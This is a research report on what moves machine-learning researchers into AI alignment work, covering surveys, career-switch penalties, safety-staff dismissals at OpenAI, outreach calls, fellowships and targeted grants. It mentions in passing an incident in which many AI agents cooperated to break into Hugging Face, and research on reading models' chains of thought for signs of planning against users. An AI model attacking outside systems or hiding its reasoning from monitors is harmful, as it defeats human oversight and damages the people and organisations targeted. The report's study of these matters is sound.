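The respondents to the old surveys would be worth contacting again, as would Gates's 97 interviewees. Anyone who still has the names behind the 2016 or 2022 answers could look up what those people work on now and write to those who have changed research topics. Outsiders could not do this with the 2019 data. Zhang and colleagues promised respondents privacy and did not release individual answers, because ML researchers are a small enough group that readers might recognize a respondent.

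## Why researchers who accept the arguments stay where they are

A researcher can accept the wrong-goal and shutdown arguments and still have reasons to keep her old subject. Some of these reasons are beliefs that new evidence could change, for example that the frontier labs will solve the problem without her. Others are disadvantages of moving that would remain however convinced she was, such as losing her standing in the field she knows.

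### Who told Gates they were interested

Of the 97 researchers Gates interviewed in 2022, 55 gave an answer when asked whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of the others said the problem wasn't theirs to address because they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions. Some would need to see examples of the danger in current systems, and others felt too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit.

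The 13 of 55 who were interested make up 24%, which is probably too high for researchers in general, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought human-level AI would never come. If none of the 42 people who weren't asked were interested, the share would be 13%. The same bias makes the 55 a reasonable group in which to look for people who accept the arguments but stay where they are, and about three quarters of them showed no interest.

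Researchers who accepted the arguments tended to be more widely cited, but those interested in alignment work were not. Widely cited researchers may have more to lose by moving.

### What people who want to join are missing

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety. Its question about what would help them drew answers from 89 people in industry and 31 in universities. Those in industry mostly wanted jobs, internships, fellowships and ways to signal their ability. Academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, and worried less about funding. An academic with a salary and some freedom to choose her topics can start as soon as she finds a problem, while an engineer usually has to find another employer first.

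AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on AI safety, asked participants what they would do next. The vast majority of the 61 who answered planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and many wanted to read more or to start or finish a doctorate. Only two said they would seek funding, but money may still have mattered to the rest, because a job pays a salary.

Both surveys reached people already drawn to the field, so they show what delays willing people better than why others decline. They also predate many of today's training programmes and jobs. Still, the academics in the 2021 survey and the interested researchers in Gates's interviews, most of whom worked at universities, made much the same request for a specific problem they could work on with their existing skills.

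The table sorts the main reasons for staying into beliefs and costs, though some overlap. For example, a researcher who can't find a problem may not have looked for one, because she doubts there is a good one.

| Reason for staying | Belief or cost | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| No specific problem to work on | Mostly a cost, since finding one takes time and guidance | A project close to her present work |
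| Loss of standing | Cost | A smaller change of subject, or a permanent post |
| Family and visas | Cost | Remote posts, or posts in more cities |
| Insecure safety jobs | Cost | A post to return to |
| No sign of the danger in current systems | Belief | Experiments and real incidents |
| Others have it in hand | Belief | Evidence of what the labs cannot yet do |
| Doubt that the work helps | Belief | Alignment methods that work on deployed models |
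| Skills more useful elsewhere | Belief | A comparison with what she would do instead |

### The "pivot penalty"

A mid-career researcher who changes subject gives up part of what she has built, including her knowledge of the literature and the colleagues who can vouch for her. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues measured the penalty for such moves across science. They compared the journals each new paper cited with those its author had cited previously, and gave it a score from close to zero for the same mix of journals to close to one for entirely different journals.

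A study analyzed 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, and used a similar method to analyze 1.7 million US patents. According to Nature Asia (2025), researchers who moved further from their previous work found it harder to publish, and their papers attracted fewer citations and were less likely to be among the 5% most cited. The team called this the pivot penalty.

Some of the difference may arise because researchers whose old work is going badly have more reason to try something else. The team also looked at the COVID-19 pandemic, when many scientists turned to one urgent subject at once. Papers on COVID-19 had more impact than usual because people wanted the information, but their impact was markedly lower the further their authors had moved from their earlier work. Similarly, newcomers to alignment may gain from the growing interest in the subject and still do worse than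 colleagues who started closer to it. But alignment is a young field, so even its established researchers have had only a few years' head start.

The penalty depends on how far a researcher moves, and many moves from ML to alignment are short. A researcher who goes from training language models to testing whether they deceive people will cite many of the same sources as before. Bowman made roughly this kind of move. Someone who goes from image recognition to the mathematics of rational agents has much more to learn and fewer contacts who can help. A mid-career ML researcher can therefore reduce the penalty by looking for an alignment problem that needs her existing methods. The interviewees also asked for problems of this kind.

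A doctoral student has less to give up. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to enter a different subject from their last degree. After controlling for grades, test scores, the programme and other factors, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. An undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would have had the same effect.

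Students who changed subject also took longer to finish. At any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7% lower than for students who had stayed in their field. Their publications and citations were similar, so the main disadvantage seems to have been the delay. Xiang and colleagues classified subjects quite broadly, so a student who moved from image recognition to alignment would often not count as having changed subject. Their figures are probably more useful for a physicist who wants to do alignment research than for a computer scientist.

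Students who changed subject were no more likely than others to be among the most cited fifth of their year, though people who recruit outsiders sometimes hope that a few will bring a breakthrough from their old field. In the study, a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new subject appeared to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. This result was statistically significant on two measures of distance between subjects, but not on the main one.

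Citations matter to hiring committees and grant panels, even if they may not matter much in themselves to a researcher who switches because she fears a catastrophe. Duvenaud told Gates that status was probably his main motive.

The time needed to retrain is the more awkward problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher needs two years to become as useful in alignment as she was in her old subject. Those two years are a tenth of the time remaining if she expects human-level AI in 20 years, and two fifths if she expects it in five. A shorter timeline therefore makes the problem more urgent, but it also means that retraining takes up more of the time left. Someone with a very short timeline may sensibly choose something she can do immediately, as Coxon did.

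### An attempt that ended after four years

People who decide against a switch rarely explain why in public. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn (2020) described why he gave up after trying for four years to become an alignment researcher. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and had never been an established ML researcher. He thought his weak background in mathematics and ML held him back, but most of Gates's interviewees would not have that problem.

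His other difficulties could affect anyone. rmoehn had nine months of funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but two grant-making funds then turned him down. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from the cities where alignment researchers work. For family reasons he did not want to move, and he knew of no alignment organization that would hire him remotely. A research camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not get money to live on while it ran.

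Each problem made the others worse. He had no time for research without money, and he could not convince funders without results. Because he lived so far away, he also met few people who might have recommended him. He thought his biggest mistake was trying to produce results from the start instead of spending two or three years learning ML. He also regretted switching areas, since he had to start from scratch each time.

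rmoehn did not stop believing in the cause. He told his readers to stay in alignment, and he considered earning money to donate to it. But he had spent four years doing what he thought he should do, and now he wanted to do what he enjoyed. When he wrote software, he could see whether it worked, while research always left him wondering whether it was useful.

Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers stay where they are because of family or a visa. A researcher whose right to live in a country depends on her job can't easily spend nine months on a grant and then wait for an offer. Among the doctoral applicants, those who made larger changes of subject were slightly less likely to be international (47.8%, against 51.3% of those who stayed in their field). This would fit with foreign students being able to take fewer risks, but the difference is small and could have many other causes.

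### Reasons that depend on a belief

Some interviewees wanted to see the danger in current systems before they would work on it. That reason is weaker now than it was in 2022. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, and researchers at the company had to read the agents' written reasoning to find out what had happened. An interviewee who sincerely gave this reason in 2022 should at least have looked at the subject again since the break-in.

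Gates also found that many researchers thought other people were "on top of this". They expected companies, governments or society to put rules and safety measures in place. Gates suggested telling them how small and poorly funded the safety community is compared with the teams building the systems. By 2026 researchers could also hear from the people they were relying on. Hubinger, for example, admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

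A weaker version of this belief is more plausible. The labs have the strongest models, so a researcher elsewhere may be right that she would add little to the experiments they are already running. She could still choose a problem they neglect, as Duvenaud did when he went back to Toronto.

Doubt that alignment work helps is harder to answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something its users would not want. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who co-led a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve this ability, later joined OpenAI. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, the company has since changed its models' design so that they can think for longer before writing down each piece of the chain. This seems to make the models more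 capable, but it may also make their reasoning harder to follow.

OpenAI says it still invests heavily in keeping its models' reasoning readable. But the case shows that a company can weaken a safety method by changing its models for other reasons, and a researcher who has spent years on the method may have no say. Still, reading a chain of thought is a specific problem close to ordinary language-model research, the kind Gates's interviewees said they lacked.

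A researcher may also doubt the whole field, as Krueger does, or only her own ability to contribute. She could test a doubt about her ability without much effort by trying a side project. If she doubts the field, more alignment results of the usual kind are unlikely to persuade her, because she thinks the methods will not work for systems more intelligent than people.

Other researchers think their skills are more useful elsewhere. Someone who develops better tools for reading medical scans may well save more lives than she would as a mediocre alignment researcher. But this reason is also convenient, because it lets people keep doing work they like. Bengio came to think he had used his long timeline as a similar excuse.

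A researcher's later work is some guide to whether she stays because of her beliefs or because of what she would give up by moving. Some of Gates's interviewees worried more about misuse than about AI with the wrong goals. If they have since worked on preventing misuse, that belief probably guided them. If they are still improving the same algorithms, they more likely stayed because of what they would give up.

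### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A researcher who switches may find her new job less secure than her old one. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of the dismissals. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of telling an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, about the internal design of its models. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to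 the press.

OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had itself brought in to investigate the attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said OpenAI objected to her opening an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. All three deny sharing confidential information and believe OpenAI punished them for pressing it on safety.

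OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described, and that OpenAI does not fire anyone for raising concerns. The company also told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

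Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The different reasons don't prove that OpenAI invented them, since three people can break different rules. But the company has not said what the further breach was. Understanding AI points out that a company that had punished its staff for criticism would have strong reasons to deny it. The three also have reasons to deny a leak.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But in November the company agreed to give METR and three other outside assessors access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic, which had offered outside evaluators the same access as employees.

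### The dispute over the preparedness team

A safety researcher can also lose her team without losing her job. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed safeguards. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, and that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety.

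The two sides largely agree about the facts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that both describe senior staff taking charge of separate risks, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The sides disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Adnkronos reported in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* that Dylan Scandinaro, who had left Anthropic in February to lead the unit, would stay at OpenAI to study AI that improves itself.

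Earlier changes at OpenAI make the Financial Times report easier to believe. In 2024 the company ended its Superalignment team, which it had set up to work out how to safely build AI more intelligent than people, and it later dissolved two other units working on long-term risk. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that two heads of the preparedness team left the role in less than a year, and that OpenAI was already spreading the team's work across several teams in 2025. One former head went on to work on AI reasoning, and the other became an intern on healthcare applications.

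OpenAI has also lost senior staff outside safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) listed the recent departures of the chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer, along with those of three people responsible for safety, ethics or long-term questions. Without dismissal and departure rates for safety staff and everyone else, nobody can tell whether safety jobs there are less secure than others. For an academic, the more relevant comparison is with the post she would leave. A professor on leave, as Bowman was, can return to the university, but a researcher who gave up her post, or whose visa depends on the new job, risks far more.

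### Do such events put off recruits?

No published figures appear to show that the dismissals or the changes to the preparedness team have deterred anyone from entering alignment research. The evidence concerns people who already work at the labs. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in showing that the dismissals did harm. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quoted Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, warning staff at every lab that they could lose their jobs at any moment.

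Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear scandals because staff might decide their employers are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. If he is right, executives expect scandals to deter some people from working for them, but he gave no data on applicants.

The labs could test this by comparing applications for safety posts, and the share of offers that candidates accept, before and after October 2026. Even a clear fall at OpenAI would not show that fewer people were entering alignment research, because some candidates might go to other labs, universities or non-profits instead. METR, for example, has since hired Greenblatt.

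## Outreach calls, fellowships and mentors: what personal contact changes

After the 2022 interviews, Gates founded Arkose, a small non-profit that tried to provide in a single conversation the information and specific problems that interested interviewees had asked for. Arkose's calls and the fellowships that pair newcomers with a mentor are the closest thing to an experiment in this report, because their organizers tried to change what people work on and then counted the results. But neither Arkose nor the fellowships appear to have published a comparison with similar people who didn't get a call or a fellowship place.

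### Arkose's 311 calls

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held one-on-one calls with 311 ML professionals. Each week it emailed 200 to 500 people who had papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and 2.3% replied. These emails led to 179 of the calls. The other calls were with people who had been referred or had applied themselves, and who usually knew more about AI safety already.

Calls lasted 37 minutes on average. Arkose's staff explained the arguments about catastrophic risk, described alignment research close to people's work, and went through jobs, grants and courses that might suit them. Staff could also introduce them to one of 41 experts. Afterwards, 114 people set goals and agreed to let Arkose check on their progress, but 96% of people had only one call.

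Arkose asked for feedback immediately after the first call. About 52% gave it, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, which is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose called. The people who didn't answer may have been just as pleased, or they may have lost interest. Arkose's two earlier counts gave similar results.

| Calls so far | Gave feedback | Reported acceleration | Share of everyone called | Reported a changed trajectory |
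|---|---|---|---|---|
| 161 | 86 | 79% | 42% | 3 people |
| 223 | 115 | 77% | 40% | 3 people |
| 311 | about 162 | 78% | 41% | Not published |

In the earliest of these counts, Arkose reported that 61.6% of the 86 people who had given feedback expected an acceleration of up to three months, and 13.9% expected one of three to twelve months. Only three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of trajectory, the answer closest to a switch. The number was still three after 29 more people had given feedback.

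In a funding request, Arkose put the cost of its programme at about $1,000 a call, so the first 223 calls cost about $74,000 for each of the three people whose trajectories changed. That would be cheap if all three were professors who had moved their groups into alignment, but Arkose did not say what they went on to do. It argued that getting a professor involved one to three months sooner was a great outcome in itself.

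The people who gave feedback were predicting their own behavior, and they were giving their answers to an organization that had just helped them for free. Many also had no good way to judge how much sooner they would join the field because of that help. Arkose estimated that 46% of the people it reached by cold email had no prior knowledge of AI safety and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Someone who has just heard of the field can't know when she would otherwise have joined it. If she answers "three months", that probably reflects how interested she was when she filled in the form more than how much sooner she will join.

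Evidence of what people did later is scarce. After 223 calls, Arkose had 12 replies to a form it sent six months after each call. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Nearly everyone answered Gates's follow-up, and only 15% of those who did reported a new action. The 12 who answered Arkose's form may have been the ones with something to report. When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or publications, it replied that privacy made it hard to share specific successes.

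Testimonials on Arkose's website suggest how its calls helped. Brad Knox, a computer science professor, wrote that he had already realized his research vision resembled the alignment community's, and that Arkose gave him his first overview of the field and its funding. Hannes Whittingham, an ML scientist, felt better prepared for a career change he was already planning. Arkose chose these testimonials, so they should show its calls at their best, and both men describe help with a move they already wanted to make.

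Arkose closed because it ran out of money. Several funders had said it was close to meeting their standard, but most gave little or no explanation. Arkose guessed that they feared clumsy outreach would put senior researchers off the subject. Its earlier funding request had named three ways the plan could fail. First, there might be too few suitable people, and the response rate to cold emails had in fact fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after Gates handed over to a new director. Arkose thought this was because it had written to the most likely candidates first, and because the new director was in Britain and could offer Americans only morning calls. Second, changing direction in mid-career might be too much to ask of people who had only just heard the arguments. Third, a shortage of researchers might not be what was holding AI safety back, since many of the best jobs and grants were already very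 competitive.

### What the fellowships report

Fellowships offer far more contact than a call. MATS places fellows with an experienced researcher for 12 weeks. Its winter 2027 programme offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and a budget for computing power. Anthropic runs a four-month programme in which its own researchers mentor fellows, and it advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week for its 2026 groups.

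In 2024, MATS surveyed people who had attended its first four programmes, between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on methods of controlling AI systems, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together, these groups make up 78% of respondents, or about 36% of everyone who attended if we count only the people known to have stayed, as with Arkose. More recently, MATS reported that 75% of all its alumni from before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". This covers more people but also a wider field, so we can't tell from the two figures whether the share has changed.

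Since early 2025, more than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellows programme. Anthropic says over 65% of them have published work from it, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic. The second figure partly reflects Anthropic's hiring decisions, because the company chooses the fellows, watches them work for four months and then decides whom to employ. The programme has also expanded beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks in ML systems and reinforcement learning, so future totals may include people who do capabilities work.

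These programmes publish little about how many fellows were already ML researchers. MATS reported the highest degree its survey respondents held (a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40% and a doctorate for 20%) but not their subjects. Anthropic says that fellows need no doctorate, ML experience or published papers, and that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Many fellows are therefore starting a career or entering ML from another field, which this report does not count as a switch.

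A few individual cases come close. One former fellow had worked as an ML engineer and thought they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in that job. *Our Fellows*, from another fellowship programme, ERA, profiles May Dixit, who did ML experimentation at YouTube Safety for more than five years before studying self-preservation in AI models. MATS also quotes a doctoral student who planned to pause their degree to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, and a researcher who had returned to a postdoc on other topics and thought about alignment only in their spare time.

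### Why the placement rate is not an effect

People who apply to MATS have already decided that they want to do safety research, so these figures don't show that the fellowship turns three out of four people into safety researchers. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers (MATS, 2026). Applicants had to explain their motivation, and the Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, describes some tangible research output as a requirement in practice.

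As a hypothetical example, suppose 90 of 120 fellows later work in AI safety. If 80 of them would have done so without the fellowship, it added 10 people, and if 30 would have, it added 60. The placement rate is 75% in both cases, but the number added depends on what such determined and able people do when they don't get a place.

Kidd has argued that many applicants rejected by MATS are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options, and that its fellows should be compared with junior researchers who move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor. If he is right, MATS may add a good deal. But his argument also implies that MATS attracts people who would try to enter the field anyway. A record of what rejected applicants did next would be more informative than another survey of alumni.

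Selection may also work against some established ML researchers. In the 2026 process, research skills made up half of the total score for projects based on experiments, but applicants whose experience was distant from the chosen projects kept only 60% of that half. An expert in image recognition could lose a fifth of the total score this way. This is reasonable if mentors want people who can start quickly, but it makes applicants who would have to change subject the most less likely to get a place.

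### Eleven routes into the field

The organization Nonlinear interviewed eleven people about how they got into AI safety. All of them knew of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, or of the rationalist community around LessWrong. Most were active in one or both. Three said *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, was particularly important in their decision, and three said the same of writing by the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Many had attended a programme for early-career researchers.

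Four of the eleven had done ML or other AI work unrelated to safety. Alex Turner was doing a PhD in AI when he read *Superintelligence* in 2017, which convinced him that safety was a big problem. He taught himself the relevant mathematics, sought out safety researchers and won an internship at Russell's centre in Berkeley in 2018. He then changed his whole research focus and his supervisor.

Ethan Perez first took up ML because 80,000 Hours suggested that it could be an impactful career. He moved towards safety during his doctorate, particularly after he read a paper proposing that AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their answers. Ondrej Bajgar read a popular article about AI in college, learned ML and took a job at IBM Watson. At large conferences, he gradually began to worry that the field was moving quickly and ignoring long-term effects. He joined a research programme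 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute only after that.

William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, had read about AI safety as a student, before working at Google for a year and a half. He may have meant to work on safety all along and gone to Google to learn ML, though on a CV he looks like someone who switched to safety later.

In all four accounts, reading or the person's own observation came before the programme or internship. Personal contact seems to have mattered most when people already believed in the problem and needed a way to work on it. Gates, also among the eleven, instead came to Russell's centre through an interest in models of human thought, and the centre introduced them to AI safety.

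Nonlinear warned that the eleven people it interviewed were not a random sample and that its results may have survivorship bias, since it did not interview people who read *Superintelligence* but did not move into alignment. The sample also dates from a time when a few communities were almost the only way into the field. Turner, for example, moved four years before ChatGPT, so his route may be less common now.

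### Close networks and uniform thinking

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study these shared readings and programmes in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that several overlapping communities, interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival, have merged into one community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In their view, the community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

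Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and decides to work on the risks of AI. She then takes a job building large language models and reads safety papers in her spare time. The network can thus lead someone worried about AI into a frontier lab as well as into alignment research, much as career advice led Perez into ML.

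If the same circle recruits newcomers, teaches them and funds their work, they may hear few good objections, and researchers may agree because they learned from the same people. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises this concern about a field in which researchers and funders often live and work in the same few places, so that groupthink can be mistaken for truth. One of its examples is the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's individual parts. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called this interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. If he is right, mentors and funders influence which alignment problem a newcomer chooses, even if she decided to enter the field without their influence.

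AI safety had few researchers for most of its history, so it's not surprising that they know one another. Close ties also save time in a field where a conference paper can be out of date by the time it appears. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger from the internet but not someone he knows. Members also argue in public on LessWrong, often in more detail and much faster than they could in a journal. They don't all agree on research either, and Hendrycks, one of Nonlinear's eleven interviewees, criticizes one of the community's most popular research programmes.

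*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. This suggests that alignment researchers are more willing to admit doubts about their own work than to have outsiders test it. However, only one person classified the papers, and the pilot did not include other ML papers, which might do no better.

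A close network can also repel people. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said academics used to view alignment as suspiciously as they would "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". One former MATS fellow wrote that the programme made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement. People who react like this are probably less likely to fill in an alumni survey or Arkose's feedback form, so the published averages may overstate how much contact helps. Still, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, so the field's reputation is evidently not putting off most young researchers.

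### Information, permission and offers

Personal contact could lead a researcher to switch to alignment in three ways. She might hear a new argument or learn of an alignment problem close to her own work. She might stop worrying that colleagues will think her odd, because someone she respects takes the subject seriously. Or she might be offered a job, a grant or a mentor.

Gates's 2022 interviews come closest to testing the effect of information alone, because Gates offered arguments but no job or project. Many interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but few said the conversations led them to act. Gates was a friendly stranger and not an ML researcher, so interviewees probably got little sense of permission to move into alignment.

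Permission seems to matter to academics in particular. Arkose found it useful to stress the "simple legitimacy" of alignment research, meaning that researchers can publish it at top conferences and get funding for it. Duvenaud is a weaker example, because he described admiring AI safety people more than needing their reassurance. Permission is also the hardest of the three to detect. Few researchers would say on a form that they had been waiting for somebody important to approve, and a respected colleague who takes alignment seriously usually explains why, which supplies information too.

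Fellowships help people move into alignment mainly by making a job offer more likely. People who apply to MATS already know that alignment research exists, so a lack of basic information can't have been holding them back. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, they most often mentioned better skills (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). An unsigned analysis of the results concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, although skills come first in its own table. That conclusion is fair if the last three benefits are added together, since all of them make a job offer more likely.

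In the 2024 survey, 82% of MATS alumni called their peers a significant or the most valuable part of the program, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One alumnus wrote that without a competent and caring community they would probably be less committed to a career in AI safety. Money was decisive for some alumni, but 30% would have come without any stipend.

Arkose's results can't separate the three, because a typical call included all of them. Arkose did have the data for a rough test, since it assessed how much the people it reached by cold email knew about AI safety beforehand and asked how much the call had accelerated their involvement in the field. If information matters most, the people who knew least should report the largest effect, but if offers matter most, those who already knew the arguments should report at least as large an effect. Arkose doesn't appear to have published this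 comparison.

### An experiment that could separate them

A better test would assign researchers to different kinds of contact at random. The organizers could invite authors from the large ML conferences to a paid conversation about AI, without mentioning alignment. Those who accepted would answer questions about their beliefs, timelines and current subject before the organizers assigned them to one of four groups.

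| Group | Who talks to her | Subject | What she can take up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A stranger | Another question about AI | Nothing |
| Information | A stranger | An alignment problem close to her work | Nothing |
| Permission | A respected researcher from her own subfield | The same alignment problem | Nothing |
| Offer | A stranger | The same alignment problem | Six months of funding and a named mentor |

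The difference between the information and comparison groups would show the effect of information. Comparing the information group with each of the other two would show the extra effect of a respected messenger and of an offer. The speakers would have to follow the same outline, because otherwise the respected researcher might have more effect just by explaining the problem better.

With 120 people in each group, the experiment would have about a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 30% in the share who start an alignment project within a year. Switches to alignment research are rarer, so detecting a rise from 1% to 4% would take about 420 people in each group. The organizers could start with the smaller version, then follow the participants' publications for several years, using raters who don't know which group each author was in.

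Even the smaller version would cost about $480,000 for 480 conversations at Arkose's price, before any funding for the offer group. At Arkose's 2.3% response rate, the organizers would need to write to about 21,000 people, even if everyone who replied took part. That is slightly more than AI Impacts contacted for its 2024 survey. Paying participants, as Gates did, should raise the response rate.

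MATS could run a cheaper experiment on its own applicants. It already has more good candidates than places, and in its analysis of past programmes the application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so it would lose little by allocating 60 places by lottery among 120 borderline applicants. Two years later, it could compare how many people in each group were working on alignment. It would probably detect a difference as large as 75% against 50%, but not a much smaller one. The experiment would measure the effect of the whole fellowship, including the mentor, peers and stipend, but it would reveal little about mid-career ML researchers unless enough of them applied.

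In both experiments, the organizers should count the researchers who work on alignment again after the funding ends, because some may go back to their old subjects.

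## Grants, salaries and new posts: how far money draws researchers in

Money can attract researchers to alignment who would otherwise have kept their old subject, or it can support those who already wanted to move but could not afford to. Funders see much the same thing in either case, an application followed by some papers on alignment. The difference matters when a funder decides whether to spend more. A larger fund can reach researchers who have never considered alignment if grants attract new people, but if grants only support those who already want to move, it adds nobody once all of them have an offer.

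The best evidence comes from other sciences, where economists have tracked who applied for funding reserved for a topic the funder chose, and what the applicants did afterwards.

### The price of a small change of subject

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much extra grant money it takes to make a scientist change direction. He studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, which often lets scientists propose their own projects but also issues calls for work on specific topics. According to his *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a call of the kind he studied sets aside $2 million to $3 million for one narrow topic, such as treating opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

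For each funding call, Myers combined the amount of money offered, the similarity of the call's aims to each scientist's earlier work, and which scientists applied. He judged similarity by comparing the wording of the call with the wording of the scientist's published abstracts. For example, if 10% of scientists apply to a $2 million call in their own subject, and 10% also apply to a $5 million call in a less familiar one, the extra $3 million exactly offsets the difference in subject. Myers's model also accounted for competition, since scientists have less reason to apply when they expect many rivals. According to a summary by ACSH, an American group that comments on science and health, scientists treated one more competitor as equivalent to losing about $80,000 of the award.

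Myers's figures differ between versions of the study. According to the working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting point of roughly $330,000 a year. In 2019 Myers wrote that a scientist would expect about $4 million to make a 30% change, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. The two sums are similar, since an extra $1 million a year over a typical four-year grant comes to $4 million. The abstract of the published paper, Myers (2020), *The Elasticity of Science*, gives no sum, only the finding that even a small change requires substantial funding. The rough size of the figures is therefore more reliable than their exact values.

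A 30% change is also smaller than it sounds. In ACSH's example, a researcher developing a vaccine against one virus moves to a different virus but keeps the same research animal and approach. An ML researcher might similarly go from studying altered pictures that fool an image classifier to studying altered prompts that fool a chatbot, which many people would not call a switch.

Scientists' decisions to apply for a grant depended far more on how close the call was to their earlier work than on the money it offered. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. Alignment funders should therefore expect most of their applicants to come from neighbouring subjects, such as the robustness or evaluation of language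 models, however generous the grants are.

Myers also followed the scientists who won. He compared applications of equal quality whose chances differed only because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget, so the grant was the main difference between winners and losers. The winners published 16% to 24% more, according to ACSH's summary, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, about when a typical grant ran out, so most of the scientists had not permanently changed direction.

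### Losing applicants who moved anyway

Mancuso and Broström (2023) complicate this picture in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, a study of 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research issued between 2011 and 2018. They used software to measure how closely each scientist's papers matched the text of a call, before and after it was issued. They then compared winners, losing applicants, and similar scientists who were eligible but did not apply.

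Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no faster than losers. Differences in how much the two groups published did not explain this. The lack of any shift was most striking among male and junior winners.

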